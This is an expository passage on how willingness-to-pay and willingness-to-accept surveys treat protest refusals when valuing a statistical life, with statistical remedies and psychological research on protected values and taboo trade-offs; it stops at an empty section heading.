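The answers to a willingness-to-accept survey may not have an average. Suppose a survey asks another 1,000 people how much money they would want for accepting an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Four hundred name sums that average $1,000, and the other 600 say no sum would be enough.

The analyst can't add "no sum" to a dollar amount, so the mean is undefined. If she counts each refusal as an infinite bid, the mean and the median are both infinite. Extreme answers usually affect the median less, because it depends only on the people in the middle, but here the 500th and 501st of the 1,000 people, ranked from lowest demand to highest, both refused.

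If the analyst drops the refusers, the average is $1,000, which implies a rate of $10 million per statistical life. That rate looks reasonable and is close to the EPA's default, but it describes only 40% of the sample. A reader who saw only the final figure would have no reason to suspect that most people had rejected the deal.

Deletion also distorts the result when refusers are a minority. Suppose 400 people refuse and 600 name a sum. The median of the full sample is finite and lies between the 500th and 501st lowest demands. Deleting the refusers moves the median to between the 300th and 301st, much closer to the people who demand least.

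Some researchers replace enormous answers with a large but manageable number. Twenty people in the German survey entered figures such as 9,999,999. If they explained that they meant to show how highly they valued the improvement, Frey and Pirscher changed their entries to the highest values accepted in the survey, €30 for the chicken questions and €100 for the pig questions. This did little harm because it involved only 1.2% of the sample. It would not work in the example, where 60% refuse, because almost all of the result would come from a number the analyst made up. If she counts each refusal as $100,000, the VSL is $604 million, and if she counts each as $1 million, it is about $6 billion.

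### Are there better options than deletion?

Economists have developed several ways to keep some or all refusers in the calculation, but each requires an assumption about how those people would have answered.

Spike models deal with the problem that smooth curves are bad at describing a crowd of people at exactly zero. The analyst first estimates the share of people whose value is zero, s, and then estimates a separate curve for everyone else:

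average WTP = (1 − s) × average among people with a positive value

The model assumes that everyone in the spike would really pay nothing, but it doesn't identify who belongs there. In the invented WTP survey, it gives $400 if the analyst drops the refusers and leaves only the true zeros in the spike, and $300 if she includes the refusers there too. These are the same figures she had before.

A spike can prevent a smooth curve from producing spuriously high values. Halstead and colleagues fitted a curve to the New England yes/no answers in which willingness to pay depended on the logarithm of the price. Such a curve implies that everyone would pay something. Although 68% of respondents had bid zero, it put the mean at $20.43, more than twice the average bid of $9.80. When the researchers removed the protesters, the average bid rose, as expected, but the mean from the curve fell to $15.77.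 A likely reason is that protesters say no even at $5. Including them makes the curve fall more gently as the price rises, which implies that a few people would pay enormous sums. An analyst who relies on such a curve can't assume that removing protesters will raise the value.

Analysts use sample-selection models to try to estimate what protesters would have bid. In the best-known version, named after the economist James Heckman, one equation predicts who will protest and another predicts the bids of those who don't. The model estimates the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained and corrects the average bid for it. Such a correlation can arise when the survey misses something that affects both protesting and bidding. For instance, if a survey never asked about taxes, people who resent them might protest more often and also value safety less.

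The correction assumes that the unexplained parts follow a particular joint distribution, usually a bell-shaped one. It also works much better if the analyst knows of a factor that makes people protest but doesn't affect how much they value the good, and such factors are hard to find. Strazzera, Genius and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of Willingness to Pay*, compared two ways to fit a selection model to data on forest visits. The simpler two-step method can be unreliable when its explanatory variables are too strongly correlated, and the alternative takes more computation.

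The correction can be large. Frey and Pirscher cite a study of a Greek wetland in which including protest bids raised willingness to pay by 46%. Adding zeros can't raise a simple average, so the increase presumably comes from a model of what the protesters would have paid. For the $400 in the invented survey to rise by 46%, the refusers would have to be willing to pay more than $1,100 each, over twice as much as the people who made positive bids. That could be true of people who protest because they care so much, but an analyst should want direct evidence before believing it.

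Pennington, Gomes and Donaldson (2017), in *Handling Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, doubt that Heckman's assumptions are plausible for people who refuse to value a gain in health. They propose multiple imputation, which fills in each missing bid with several plausible values predicted from the rest of the data. According to Rankin and Robinson, multiple imputation produced less bias than the Heckman model. In its usual form, it assumes that a protester would have bid like a non-protester with the same recorded characteristics. The New England donations are a reason to be wary of that assumption, since protesters there gave much less than non-protesters despite resembling them in most recorded respects.

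Latent-class models assume that the public consists of several hidden groups that answer in different ways. The analyst estimates how large each group is and how likely each person is to belong to it, instead of assigning people by hand. Leamer and Lustig, in *Inferences from stated preference surveys* (2017), allow for people who ignore costs and people who ignore benefits, and estimate the share who weigh both. They describe their model as a formal basis for the common practice of excluding protesters. This is more principled than identifying protesters from a hand-written list of reasons. But if the analyst then values the good using only the people who weigh costs against benefits, she makes much the same assumption as if she had deleted the others.

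The groups also depend on the data and on the rules the analyst allows. Alberini's unstable estimate of habitual refusal in Ontario came from a simple model of this type.

Latent classes may be more useful for describing refusers than for valuing the good. Frey and Pirscher found five groups among their German respondents, two of which were especially prone to protest. One was mostly men, who ate meat often and cared relatively little about the environment. The other was mostly women, many of them students, who were altruistic and valued animal rights. Using the same m for both groups is almost certainly wrong for at least one of them.

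Another option is to ask protesters again. Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012), in *‘When to Take “No” for an Answer’?*, added about half a page of text to two British surveys, one about tropical wildlife and the other about water shortages in the Thames area. The text asked people to set aside their doubts about corrupt governments or water companies, and it cut protest zeros by about a third in both surveys. Atkinson and colleagues caution that the converted protesters' bids are still open to question, since a person may name a figure just to be obliging. Most protesters were not persuaded, and the analyst still has to choose an assumption about them.

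Halstead and colleagues recommend reporting a range when the analyst doesn't know enough to choose how to treat protesters. The lower bound counts them as zeros, and the upper bound can give them the average of the other respondents. In New England the range is $9.80 to $14.46. In the invented WTP survey, the VSL ranges from $3.0 million to $4.25 million if the upper bound gives protesters the average positive bid. The rule costing $3.5 million per death prevented falls within that range, so whether its benefits exceed its costs depends on how protesters are treated. Johnston et al. similarly advise researchers to explain how they identified protesters and to test how much the results depend on them, because there is no agreed best practice.

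The upper figure is an upper bound only if refusers value the good no more than bidders do, which is doubtful when some refuse because they value it so highly. For a reliable upper bound, the analyst needs a limit on what a refuser could pay. A limit of $5,000 per refuser raises the top of the range in the invented survey from $4.25 million to $15.5 million.

In a willingness-to-accept survey, there is no such limit. If 600 of 1,000 people turn down every offer up to $10,000 for a risk of 1 in 10,000, the median is above $10,000, and the survey provides no upper bound on it. An analyst can still report the share who refused and the largest sum they turned down, without guessing what they would have accepted.

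## Why do people refuse to trade lives for money or other benefits?

We can't infer why people refuse from the share who refuse or the largest sum they turn down. To find out, economists mostly rely on a debriefing question with a handful of replies. Psychologists have studied refusal more directly and offer two main explanations. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca attribute it to rules about what a person may do, while Philip Tetlock and his colleagues attribute it to social limits on what may be traded for money. People defend these limits so fiercely that they condemn anyone who even thinks about crossing them.

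### Rules about what a person may do

Suppose a woman won't let a factory add a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to everyone in her town, whatever it pays. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) suggest that values like hers come from rules about actions, such as "do not sell other people's safety". On this account, she cares about her own part in the deal as well as its consequences. An economist might instead say that she places an infinite value on the lives at stake.

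Placing infinite value on a life would commit her to much more than a rule against selling safety does. If nothing could outweigh a life, she should spend all her spare money on preventing deaths. She should also accept the factory's offer if the town could use the money to save more people than the fumes would kill. The rule requires neither. She can follow it by refusing the offer, and can still spend money on things like the cinema without breaking it.

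If people refuse trade-offs because they are following a rule, we would expect them to care a lot about whether anyone breaks it and less about how much harm results, which psychologists call quantity insensitivity. They should also feel more responsible for their own violations than for other people's (agent relativity) and think the rule binds everyone, including people who disagree with it. A proposal to trade should make them angry, and they should tend to deny that any trade-off is necessary, perhaps by insisting that a town could have both jobs and clean air. In five experiments, Baron and Spranca found that all of these tendencies were associated with resistance to trade-offs.

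One of their questions about agent relativity removes almost all the consequences of the choice. You can buy the last share of a special stock offer in a company that does something you oppose. If you don't buy it, someone else will, and your decision doesn't affect the price, so buying it neither helps the company nor hurts its victims. Someone who judges only by results should see no harm in buying it, while someone with a rule against taking part should think it wrong. The answers fitted the prediction, according to Lim and Baron, who tested the theory again in 1996 on about 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States.

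Lim and Baron gave the students a list of 20 actions, including exporting toxic waste to poorer countries and letting people sell a kidney for whatever price they can get. For each action, students said that they did not oppose it, that it should not be allowed unless the benefits were great enough, or that it "should not be allowed under any circumstances". The researchers counted the last answer as a protected value. The students then responded to a series of statements about the action:

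| Statement | Not opposed | Opposed unless the benefits are great | Opposed in all circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wouldn't be bad if only a few people did it | 43% | 42% | 14% |
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 43% | 50% | 36% |
| It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does it | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| It would be wrong even where everyone approved of it | 40% | 62% | 87% |
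| People have a duty to try to stop it, even if they don't think so | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| Those who say it is necessary are only looking after themselves | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Average anger, from 1 to 7 | 3.29 | 3.25 | 4.29 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that a protected value differs from ordinary opposition. Students who opposed an action but would allow it for a large enough benefit were no angrier, and no more suspicious of its defenders, than students who didn't oppose it. Anger and suspicion were higher only among students who ruled the action out. But the suspicion question measures denial only indirectly, because a person can think her opponents are selfish and still admit that the choice is hard.

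The evidence for quantity insensitivity is weaker. More than a third of the absolute opponents agreed that the action was worse if twice as many people did it, compared with only half of the ordinary opponents. When Lim and Baron averaged the answers person by person, the gap among Americans was three percentage points. People also neglect quantity when they have no principle to defend. Baron (1997) points out in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that judgments of value often reflect how important a good seems, whatever the amount on offer. An analyst therefore can't identify a protected value solely from someone giving the same answer for one death and for a hundred.

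The students gave the absolute answer 54.5% of the time. This suggests that protected values are common among people who have no reason to bargain. It doesn't show how many people would refuse to price a risk of death, because Lim and Baron chose actions that they expected to provoke such answers, and none of the actions involved taking payment for a small risk to oneself. The students were not merely posturing. Those with a protected value were only slightly more likely to think it acceptable to exaggerate their opposition in public (50% to 43%), and the reverse was true for nine of the 20 actions.

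### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

If protected values are rules against doing harm, people who hold them should object more to causing a death than to letting one happen. Suppose a vaccine would prevent ten deaths from a disease but cause five from side effects. A doctor who withholds it because she doesn't want to kill the five shows omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over less harm through action. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found in three experiments that people showed more of this bias when the harmful act would violate one of their protected values. In two of the experiments, these people also showed a weak tendency to care less about the number of acts involved.

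A rule against causing deaths could help explain why people refuse compensation for a risk more often than they refuse to pay for safety. The rule forbids taking a factory's money to accept a new danger, because doing so helps create the danger, but it doesn't forbid turning down a treatment that would reduce an existing one. If this theory is right, people should also refuse more firmly when the factory's fumes would reach their neighbours than when the whole risk would fall on themselves.

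Some protected values lead people to favour action over inaction. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, asked participants to choose between acting and not acting in a series of environmental scenarios. Participants with protected values tended to prefer acting, and they more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to. Protected values could favour action in some cases and inaction in others if people hold different rules. Someone can obey "never poison a river" by doing nothing, but may have to act to obey "protect the river". We therefore need to know what a person's rule requires to predict which survey questions she will refuse.

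Tanner and Medin also described the outcomes in positive terms to some participants and in negative terms to others. People with few protected values changed their choices with the wording, while those with strong ones did not. This counts against the view that refusals are noise, because confused or careless answers should shift with the wording at least as easily as other answers. The scenarios concerned the environment, though, and people's choices about a tiny risk of death may shift more with the wording.

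### When thinking about the offer is already wrong

Lim and Baron's students differed by country in ways that the rule theory doesn't predict. Only 9% of the Singaporeans absolutely opposed banning art that some people find offensive, compared with 28% of the Malaysians and 37% of the Americans. Singapore's government had banned such works in the past. But 58% of the Singaporeans absolutely opposed selling organs, compared with 41% of the Americans and 30% of the Malaysians. If protected values are rules, people seem to learn many of them from their society.

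Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, give a mainly social explanation of these refusals. Suppose a friend calculates that your friendship is worth $80,000. Even if the figure is generous, she has behaved less like a friend by calculating it. Tetlock and colleagues argue that lives and money are incomparable in this sense, and write that "To compare is to destroy." A parent who prices a child has failed as a parent, whereas nobody thinks less of a shopper for comparing apples with oranges.

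A taboo trade-off is a choice between a protected value and an ordinary one, such as a life against money. In a tragic trade-off, both values are protected, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. Alan Fiske's theory of social relationships has been used to explain which trades become taboo. In this theory, people deal with each other by sharing, by obeying authority, by treating everyone equally or by trading at a price. They take offense when money enters a relationship based on one of the first three. They object to pricing votes because every citizen should have exactly one, and to pricing children because families are supposed to share.

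If this is right, the taboos should vary with a person's politics. Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists, and asked them about 14 kinds of purchase. Five were routine, such as buying food or paying a lawyer. The other nine were taboo, including buying votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. The libertarians were scarcely annoyed by any of the purchases, while the Marxists disliked even some of the routine ones. There were only 12 clear libertarians and 14 clear Marxists, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that people with different politics object to different purchases.

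Tetlock and colleagues also asked the students to volunteer for a campaign against auctioning adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had just read about taboo purchases, averaging about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.4 among those who got the request first. Tetlock and colleagues think that considering the purchases made people feel morally dirty, and that they volunteered to feel clean again. They also mention a more mundane explanation, that the list made the threat of baby auctions seem more real.

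### The hospital administrator

The second experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* comes closer to the valuation of a risk of death. Each of 228 participants read about Robert, who manages a hospital's resources, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In the taboo version, Robert could save Johnny or spend the $1 million on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version, there was one liver and Robert had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick boy of six. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly. Others read that he found it very difficult and needed a long time. They then judged him on a series of scales, which the researchers combined into a score for outrage:

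| Robert's choice | Easy and quick | Difficult and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants disapproved of a man for agonising over whether to spend money on a child, but also for not agonising over which child would die. They rated the man, Robert, worst (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's other needs over the child, Johnny, and best (1.51) when he chose Johnny without hesitation.

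The most revealing case is the one in which Robert thought hard about the money before saving Johnny. Outrage at saving Johnny in the taboo version averaged 2.45. If the groups were about equal in size, a score of 1.51 for the quick decision implies about 3.4 for the slow one. Johnny lived and the hospital spent the same million dollars in both cases, so the extra outrage was about Robert's deliberation.

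This is good evidence that people condemn the weighing itself, but the experiment has two weaknesses. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it difficult and made it slowly, so we can't tell whether participants objected to the time he took or to his finding the choice hard. The taboo version also doesn't purely set money against a life, because better equipment and more talented doctors save lives too. A participant who noticed this might have seen a tragic choice between lives, with one side stated as a sum of money. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one.

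The participants were judging Robert, not refusing a trade themselves. But a valuation survey asks respondents to do roughly what Robert did, carefully and with an economist as the audience. Someone who shares the participants' view of Robert may feel that the decent thing is to refuse at once. Survey designers usually respond to refusals by offering more information and more time to think, which could make the question more offensive to her.

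The two theories make different predictions about trades that don't involve money. Tetlock's predicts that people will find it painful but respectable to trade lives against lives. Baron's predicts that someone with a rule against causing death will still refuse to kill one person to save two. Both theories are probably partly right. People in the person trade-off studies described earlier sometimes refused to compare groups of patients even though nobody had mentioned a price, so a taboo on money can't explain every refusal. But Baron's theory gives no particular reason to expect that deciding to save Johnny slowly would seem worse than deciding to save him quickly.

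### Bad but easy

People who turn down a taboo trade-off often seem to find it easy. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, asked Swiss students to make such decisions themselves. In one taboo scenario, the head of a village that had suffered a severe flood could spend the budget on flood protection or on a facelift for the village square. In one tragic scenario, a chief executive had to choose between safer working conditions and less pollution. The routine scenario was a choice between job offers. The students rated how difficult the decision was and how bad it made them feel:

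| | Routine | Taboo | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: difficulty (1 to 7) | 2.89 | 2.34 | 5.25 |
| First experiment: bad feelings (1 to 7) | 2.90 | 3.28 | 4.75 |
| Second experiment: difficulty (1 to 7) | 3.77 | 3.11 | 4.64 |
| Second experiment: bad feelings (1 to 5) | 1.86 | 2.07 | 2.74 |

Hanselmann and Tanner conclude that a protected value works as a shortcut. If only one option involves such a value, people choose that option without thinking further. Tragic choices were clearly the hardest and most unpleasant in both experiments. The evidence on taboo choices is weaker. They felt worse than the routine choice in both experiments, but the difference in the second experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

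The averages for the first experiment also combine two quite different scenarios. Students found the flood decision very easy (1.83), but it made them feel slightly better than the job offers did. The workplace safety decision made them feel bad (3.98), but they found it about as difficult as the job offers. Neither scenario was both clearly easier and clearly more unpleasant than the routine job offers.

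The flood decision may have been easy because flood protection is worth much more than new paving to a village that has just been under water, and not because of a taboo. Nearly everyone chose the flood protection, and a strict cost-benefit analyst would have found the decision easy too. To show that the protected value made the decision easy, the researchers would have needed to compare it with a routine choice that was just as one-sided.

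Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, provide stronger evidence from willingness-to-accept questions. They gave 248 people, mostly students in Oregon, short descriptions of 11 plans each, from a set of 22. Four of the 22 plans were meant to be harmless and 18 objectionable, such as a power company cutting its customers' bills by polluting more, which would cause more deaths from childhood asthma. Participants rated each plan and the possible reasons for rejecting it. Unless they liked the plan, they then stated the smallest saving for which they would approve it.

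For the objectionable plans, 46% of the answers were protests, compared with 12% for the harmless ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted zeros, absurdly large sums, and blanks with a statement such as "You couldn't pay me enough" as protests. Excluding people who liked a plan and so never had to name a sum, protests made up about 60% of the answers to the objectionable plans. The researchers didn't ask for comments and left little room for them, but some participants wrote them anyway, mostly to refuse the question about money. One wrote that nobody could pay them to increase dolphin deaths.

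Among the 13 plans with above-average disapproval, those that people disapproved of most tended to be the easiest to judge (the correlation between disapproval and difficulty was −0.80). Thinking hard may soften people's objections, or people may see no need to study the details of something they already know is wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because disapproval hardly changed when they made participants memorise a seven-digit number, scrambled the sentences or told people to think hard. This was a fairly weak test, though. The memory task and the scrambling each made only one of three scenarios seem noticeably harder, so neither can have changed people's thinking very much.

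Either way, the finding counts against confusion as the main source of these refusals, because confused respondents should find the question difficult. Participants did complain of too little information and conflicting considerations, but mostly about the plans they disliked only moderately. A clearer questionnaire might get answers from those people, but it would probably do little to change the response of someone who understood the asthma plan and thought it was disgusting.

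Even when all the sums were ridiculous, people who named larger ones disapproved more strongly on the other scales. Lichtenstein and colleagues take this to mean that people were using the dollar figure to express an attitude. If so, a person who demands $10 million a year off her electricity bill is expressing stronger disapproval than one who demands $100,000, and an analyst who averages such figures as prices has misunderstood them.

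In a second experiment, 719 students in Texas read that a state had decided not to add a lane to a dangerous road because the work would cost $20 million for each life saved. That is almost twice the EPA's default value of a statistical life, so a cost-benefit analyst would agree with the state. When asked whether they would accept a tax rebate in return, the students gave an average answer of 4.68 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("definitely"). Many of them evidently disliked the decision, but the average is too close to the middle of the scale to suggest that most ruled it out.

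The reasons people gave fit neither theory perfectly. Anger and disgust distinguished the hated plans from the harmless ones better than anything else, which fits Tetlock's theory. But participants also agreed especially strongly with a worry about bad consequences in the future, which shouldn't matter to a person who cares only about rules. On average, they rejected the statement that a plan might be all right elsewhere but that they didn't want to be a party to it. This doesn't necessarily count against agent relativity, because Lim and Baron's absolute opponents thought the actions were wrong everywhere and so would also have rejected a statement that the plan might be all right elsewhere.

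### What can an offer of money do?

In standard economics, offering people compensation should not make them less willing to accept a project. If 500 of 1,000 residents would accept a waste site for nothing, offering every resident $1,000 should keep those 500 and persuade some of the others. The psychology of refusing such trades suggests that the offer might also lose some of the 500. A resident who would have accepted the site out of duty to her country may feel insulted by the offer, because she would now be trading her neighbours' safety for money.

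Suppose the offer wins over 100 residents and offends 300 of the original 500. Acceptance falls from 500 to 300, and the developer has paid to make the site less popular. In general,

acceptance with the offer = acceptance without it + people won over − people put off

A survey that finds no change in acceptance can therefore be misleading. If the offer persuaded 300 people to accept and led another 300 to refuse, acceptance would stay at 500, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that nobody cared about the money.

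Lim and Baron cite research by Bruno Frey and colleagues, among others, in which many people refused to name any sum that would make up for a loss. These people might have rejected the plan even without an offer of money, so their refusals don't show that the offer changed anyone's mind. The study by Lichtenstein and colleagues doesn't show this either, because participants rated each plan only once, before reading how much it could save them. To measure the effect of an offer, researchers need to present the same plan to similar people with and without the money.

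The effect probably depends on what people would be giving up. Hanselmann and Tanner found that their scenarios, one of which involved a village square, aroused only mild feelings. They note that Ginges and colleagues (2007) found much stronger feelings in research on material offers in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, where a homeland was at stake.

An offer can also backfire even when people see nothing taboo about the trade. Residents may reason that a company wouldn't pay so much unless the site were more dangerous than it admits. If they reject the deal for that reason, a trustworthy measurement of the risk might change their minds.

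### Which refusals are moral?

A debriefing question can't reliably separate moral refusal from distrust. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that distrust of the managers grouped with anger and disgust. Their measures of disapproval, protest and taboo were also so closely related that they stopped trying to distinguish them. They calculated these relationships from each plan's average scores, which makes them look stronger than they would be for individuals. The plans themselves may also have created some of the overlap. A car company that leaves a deadly defect unrepaired to save money is both immoral and untrustworthy, so people who object to it on one ground will usually object on the other.

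Changing the offer should work better than asking for reasons. Suppose someone refuses to let the factory open for any sum. The researcher could then offer her the same risk on different terms:

| Reason for refusing | What might change her answer | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against causing deaths | A plan under which the risk falls only on her | More money, or a clinic instead of cash |
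| A taboo on taking money for lives | A clinic that would save other people's lives | More money |
| Distrust of the company | Independent inspectors with the power to close the factory | A clinic run by the company |
| Unfair payment | Making the owners bear the full cost | Independent inspectors |
| Disbelief in the scenario | Good evidence that the risk and the payment are real | A different payer |

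The size of the risk can also help distinguish a rule against causing deaths from distrust of the company. Someone with such a rule should refuse a risk of 1 in a million as readily as 1 in 10,000, while someone who distrusts the company may accept a risk small enough that she would still be safe if the company had understated it tenfold. However, people with protected values give less absolute answers than their principles require, so they may not keep refusing as the risk shrinks.

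A researcher who changes only one term at a time can still mistake ordinary objections for an unbreakable moral rule. Suppose a man distrusts the company and also thinks its owners should pay for the damage. He will refuse an offer that adds only independent inspectors, because the payment is still unfair, and one that fixes only the payment, because he still expects the company to cheat. A person with an unbreakable rule would also refuse both offers, so the researcher has to offer the inspectors and the fair payment together to tell the two people apart.

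## Do refusals hold when the question or the stakes change?

Psychologists have tested whether people who refuse every version of an offer give way when someone challenges the principle behind their refusal, or when the harm becomes very unlikely. Most absolute answers stay the same after a single challenge, but many people who give them will accept a small enough risk of the harm they ruled out.

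### Asking for an exception

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 actions. For each action, the students said either that it could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough or that it was never acceptable. They answered "never" 57% of the time. Eighty percent of the students ruled out exposing workers at a steel mill to hazardous chemicals, the action closest to the subject of a mortality survey.

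The interviewer then suggested that some of these answers might not be real protected values, and asked the students to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable. They thought of a benefit for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but they changed only 10% of their absolute answers. So students could often name a benefit that might justify an action and still say that no benefit would be enough, perhaps because they thought the benefit was pure fantasy, or that it would persuade other people but not them.

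Offering only two answers may also make people sound more absolute than they are. Baron and Leshner gave another 50 people a longer list of answers. For 38% of the actions, participants said they couldn't imagine any case in which the action would be acceptable. For 28%, they said the action was wrong as a general rule but that we should make exceptions if we are sure enough. Some people who answer "never" in a simpler survey would probably allow rare exceptions.

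In a third experiment, some people became absolute about actions that nobody had asked them to reconsider, and the overall share of absolute answers barely fell, from 57% to 54%. Baron and Leshner therefore ran a fourth experiment, in which some participants looked for exceptions to only half of the actions. Absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for those actions and stayed at about 46% for the others. This is good evidence that looking for exceptions changes some people's answers, and it suggests that people don't look for them unless asked.

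Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, gave 76 adults specific trades instead of asking them to imagine some. In one scenario, a factory could stop driving rare species to extinction only by cutting jobs. When asked whether a particular trade was acceptable, participants accepted trades against 17% of their protected values. When asked to name the amount that would make the trade acceptable, or enter −1 if nothing would, they named an amount for only 3%. Poliquin suggests that the second form reminded people that they could refuse. If so, some people who accept a trade in a yes/no survey would have refused any amount if the form had offered that option.

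### Making the harm smaller

Suppose a death counts as a loss of L, and a project has a probability p of causing one. The expected loss is then

expected loss = p × L

Suppose someone weighs benefits against expected losses and would accept no benefit in return for a certain death. She is treating the loss from a death as infinite, so she should also accept no benefit in return for a 1 in 10 million chance of one, because the expected loss is still infinite. If she does accept that chance for $10, the loss she assigns to a death can be no more than $10 ÷ (1/10,000,000), or $100 million.

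Baron and Leshner tested this by asking 49 people to play a US official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms included the extinction of a wild plant and an allergy that would kill one in a million people who ate the wheat. The possible benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Participants rated each pairing of a harm and a benefit at several probabilities and said whether the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm at all.

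Participants gave an absolute answer in 29% of the cases involving the deadly allergy and 11% of those involving a stomach ache. They also gave absolute answers more often when the wheat would help American farmers (30%) than when it would help malnourished children (19%). An absolute rule against a harm shouldn't depend on what we gain by breaking it, so at least some participants must have been weighing the benefits.

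This table covers the cases in which the benefit was certain, and combines all the harms:

| Chance of the harm | Approval by people without a protected value | Approval by people with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with protected values were much more willing to approve the wheat when the harm was unlikely, but they still withheld approval more than half the time when there was a 1 in 10 million chance of harm. If 300 million people ate the wheat, the allergy would kill 300 of them, so a 1 in 10 million chance of the allergy amounts to 0.00003 expected deaths.

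People who gave way at these odds may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero, and so not knowingly accepted any harm. Baron and Leshner therefore varied the number of harms as well as their probability in a final experiment with 52 people. One of the harms was refusing life-saving cancer surgery to someone who couldn't pay, which might happen once, five times, 25 times or 125 times. Changing the number of harms affected people's answers about as much when they held a protected value as when they didn't, which rounding small chances down to zero can't easily explain.

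The layout of the questions may have exaggerated the effect. Participants saw 16 combinations in order, from the least harm to the most, and a program stopped them from rating a worse combination above a better one. They could give the same answer 16 times, but a table like this suggests that the answers ought to vary.

Baron and Leshner propose using surveys to measure trade-offs for small harms, then extrapolating to larger ones. This might work for a rule that changes everyone's risk by a few in a million. It is much less reliable for a large risk, because the VSL rises with the risk.

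### Changing the words but not the harm

The participants in Tanner and Medin's framing experiment, described earlier, seem much firmer. In one scenario, polluted water had given 720 children a fatal disease. Some of the 78 students read that vaccination would save 240 children for certain, while doing nothing offered a one-third chance of saving all of them and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Others read about the same outcomes as harm to 480 children, or found the gamble attached to vaccination instead. Across four scenarios of this type, students chose to act this often:

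| Wording | Result of acting | Students with few protected values | Students with many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Certain | 69% | 80% |
| Gains | A gamble | 13% | 56% |
| Losses | Certain | 31% | 69% |
| Losses | A gamble | 69% | 58% |

Students with few protected values showed the usual pattern, preferring certainty when they read about gains and a gamble when they read about losses. Students with many protected values chose to act more often than not in all four versions of the questionnaire. But the groups had only 21 and 31 students, divided among the four versions, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of wording among students with many protected values.

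These results are compatible with Baron and Leshner's because the two teams measured different things. Tanner and Medin counted a value as protected when a student said that people should act "no matter how small the benefits." Someone can believe that a town must vaccinate its children even if the vaccine helps only a few of them, and still think some sacrifice would be too great. Tanner and Medin's experiment also changed only the description, not the expected number of children harmed. A person with a strong but limited value should ignore a change of wording but respond when the harm becomes a thousand times less likely.

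Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, show that the form of the question can reverse the result. They asked 74 students about trades such as opening a dam, which would save 20 species of fish but wipe out others downstream. Half said whether they would open it if two species would be lost, and then gave the largest loss they would accept. The other half answered five yes/no questions, with losses rising from two species to 18.

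Students who held more protected values accepted smaller losses with the first form (a correlation of −0.57) but larger losses with the second (+0.38). Bartels and Medin think that the first form draws attention to whether we should cause any harm at all, whereas the second, a series of questions, implies that some trade is expected and draws attention to the net benefit. They compare this to the owner of a family heirloom, who may refuse to sell it at any price but, once she has decided to sell, may insist on the best price out of respect for it.

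Bartels and Medin treated a willingness to accept larger losses as a sign of sensitivity to quantity. Jonathan Baron objected, as they mention in a footnote, that a student who would open the dam in all five cases gets the highest score even though the number of species made no difference to her. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect a sense of duty to save the fish, much like the preference for action that Tanner and Medin found. Whether the scores reflect duty or sensitivity to quantity, an economist who asks about a series of rising prices may get fewer refusals than one who asks a single question, without having changed what anyone values.

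### Replacing money with other lives

Every trade in the dam experiment was within one kind of good, fish for fish. People with protected values also tend to think of such trades themselves. In Baron and Leshner's fourth experiment, participants looked for exceptions to 51 of their own absolute answers and found one for 33 of them. Twenty of these exceptions were trades within one kind of good, such as lives for more lives or species for more species, and only nine involved a different kind of benefit. Participants had just answered questions about trading lives for lives, which may have prompted these exceptions.

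This matters when we interpret the fall in absolute answers from 48% to 34%. Someone who would let a vaccine kill 100 children to save 1,000 no longer believes that the deaths are unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". But she might still refuse to trade a child's life for any amount of money.

People also seem fairly comfortable choosing between two protected values. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being President and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief and cancer surgery for the poor. When both programmes were protected, participants saw nothing immoral in cutting either one in 66% of cases. They were also about twice as likely to say that such choices can always be avoided as they were with ordinary values (23% against 12%). The experiment's definition of a protected value was loose enough to include fears of a slippery slope, so some of these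 values may not have been very absolute.

Tetlock reports that redescribing a taboo trade-off can make it acceptable. Changing what is offered can also do this. Suppose a factory's fumes would cause one death a year, and its owners offer the town either $8 million a year in cash or a clinic that costs $8 million a year and would save four lives a year. A resident can refuse the cash and accept the clinic without contradicting herself, because with the clinic she accepts one death in order to save four lives. An economist would therefore be wrong to report $8 million as her price for a death.

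### Comparing deaths with incomes

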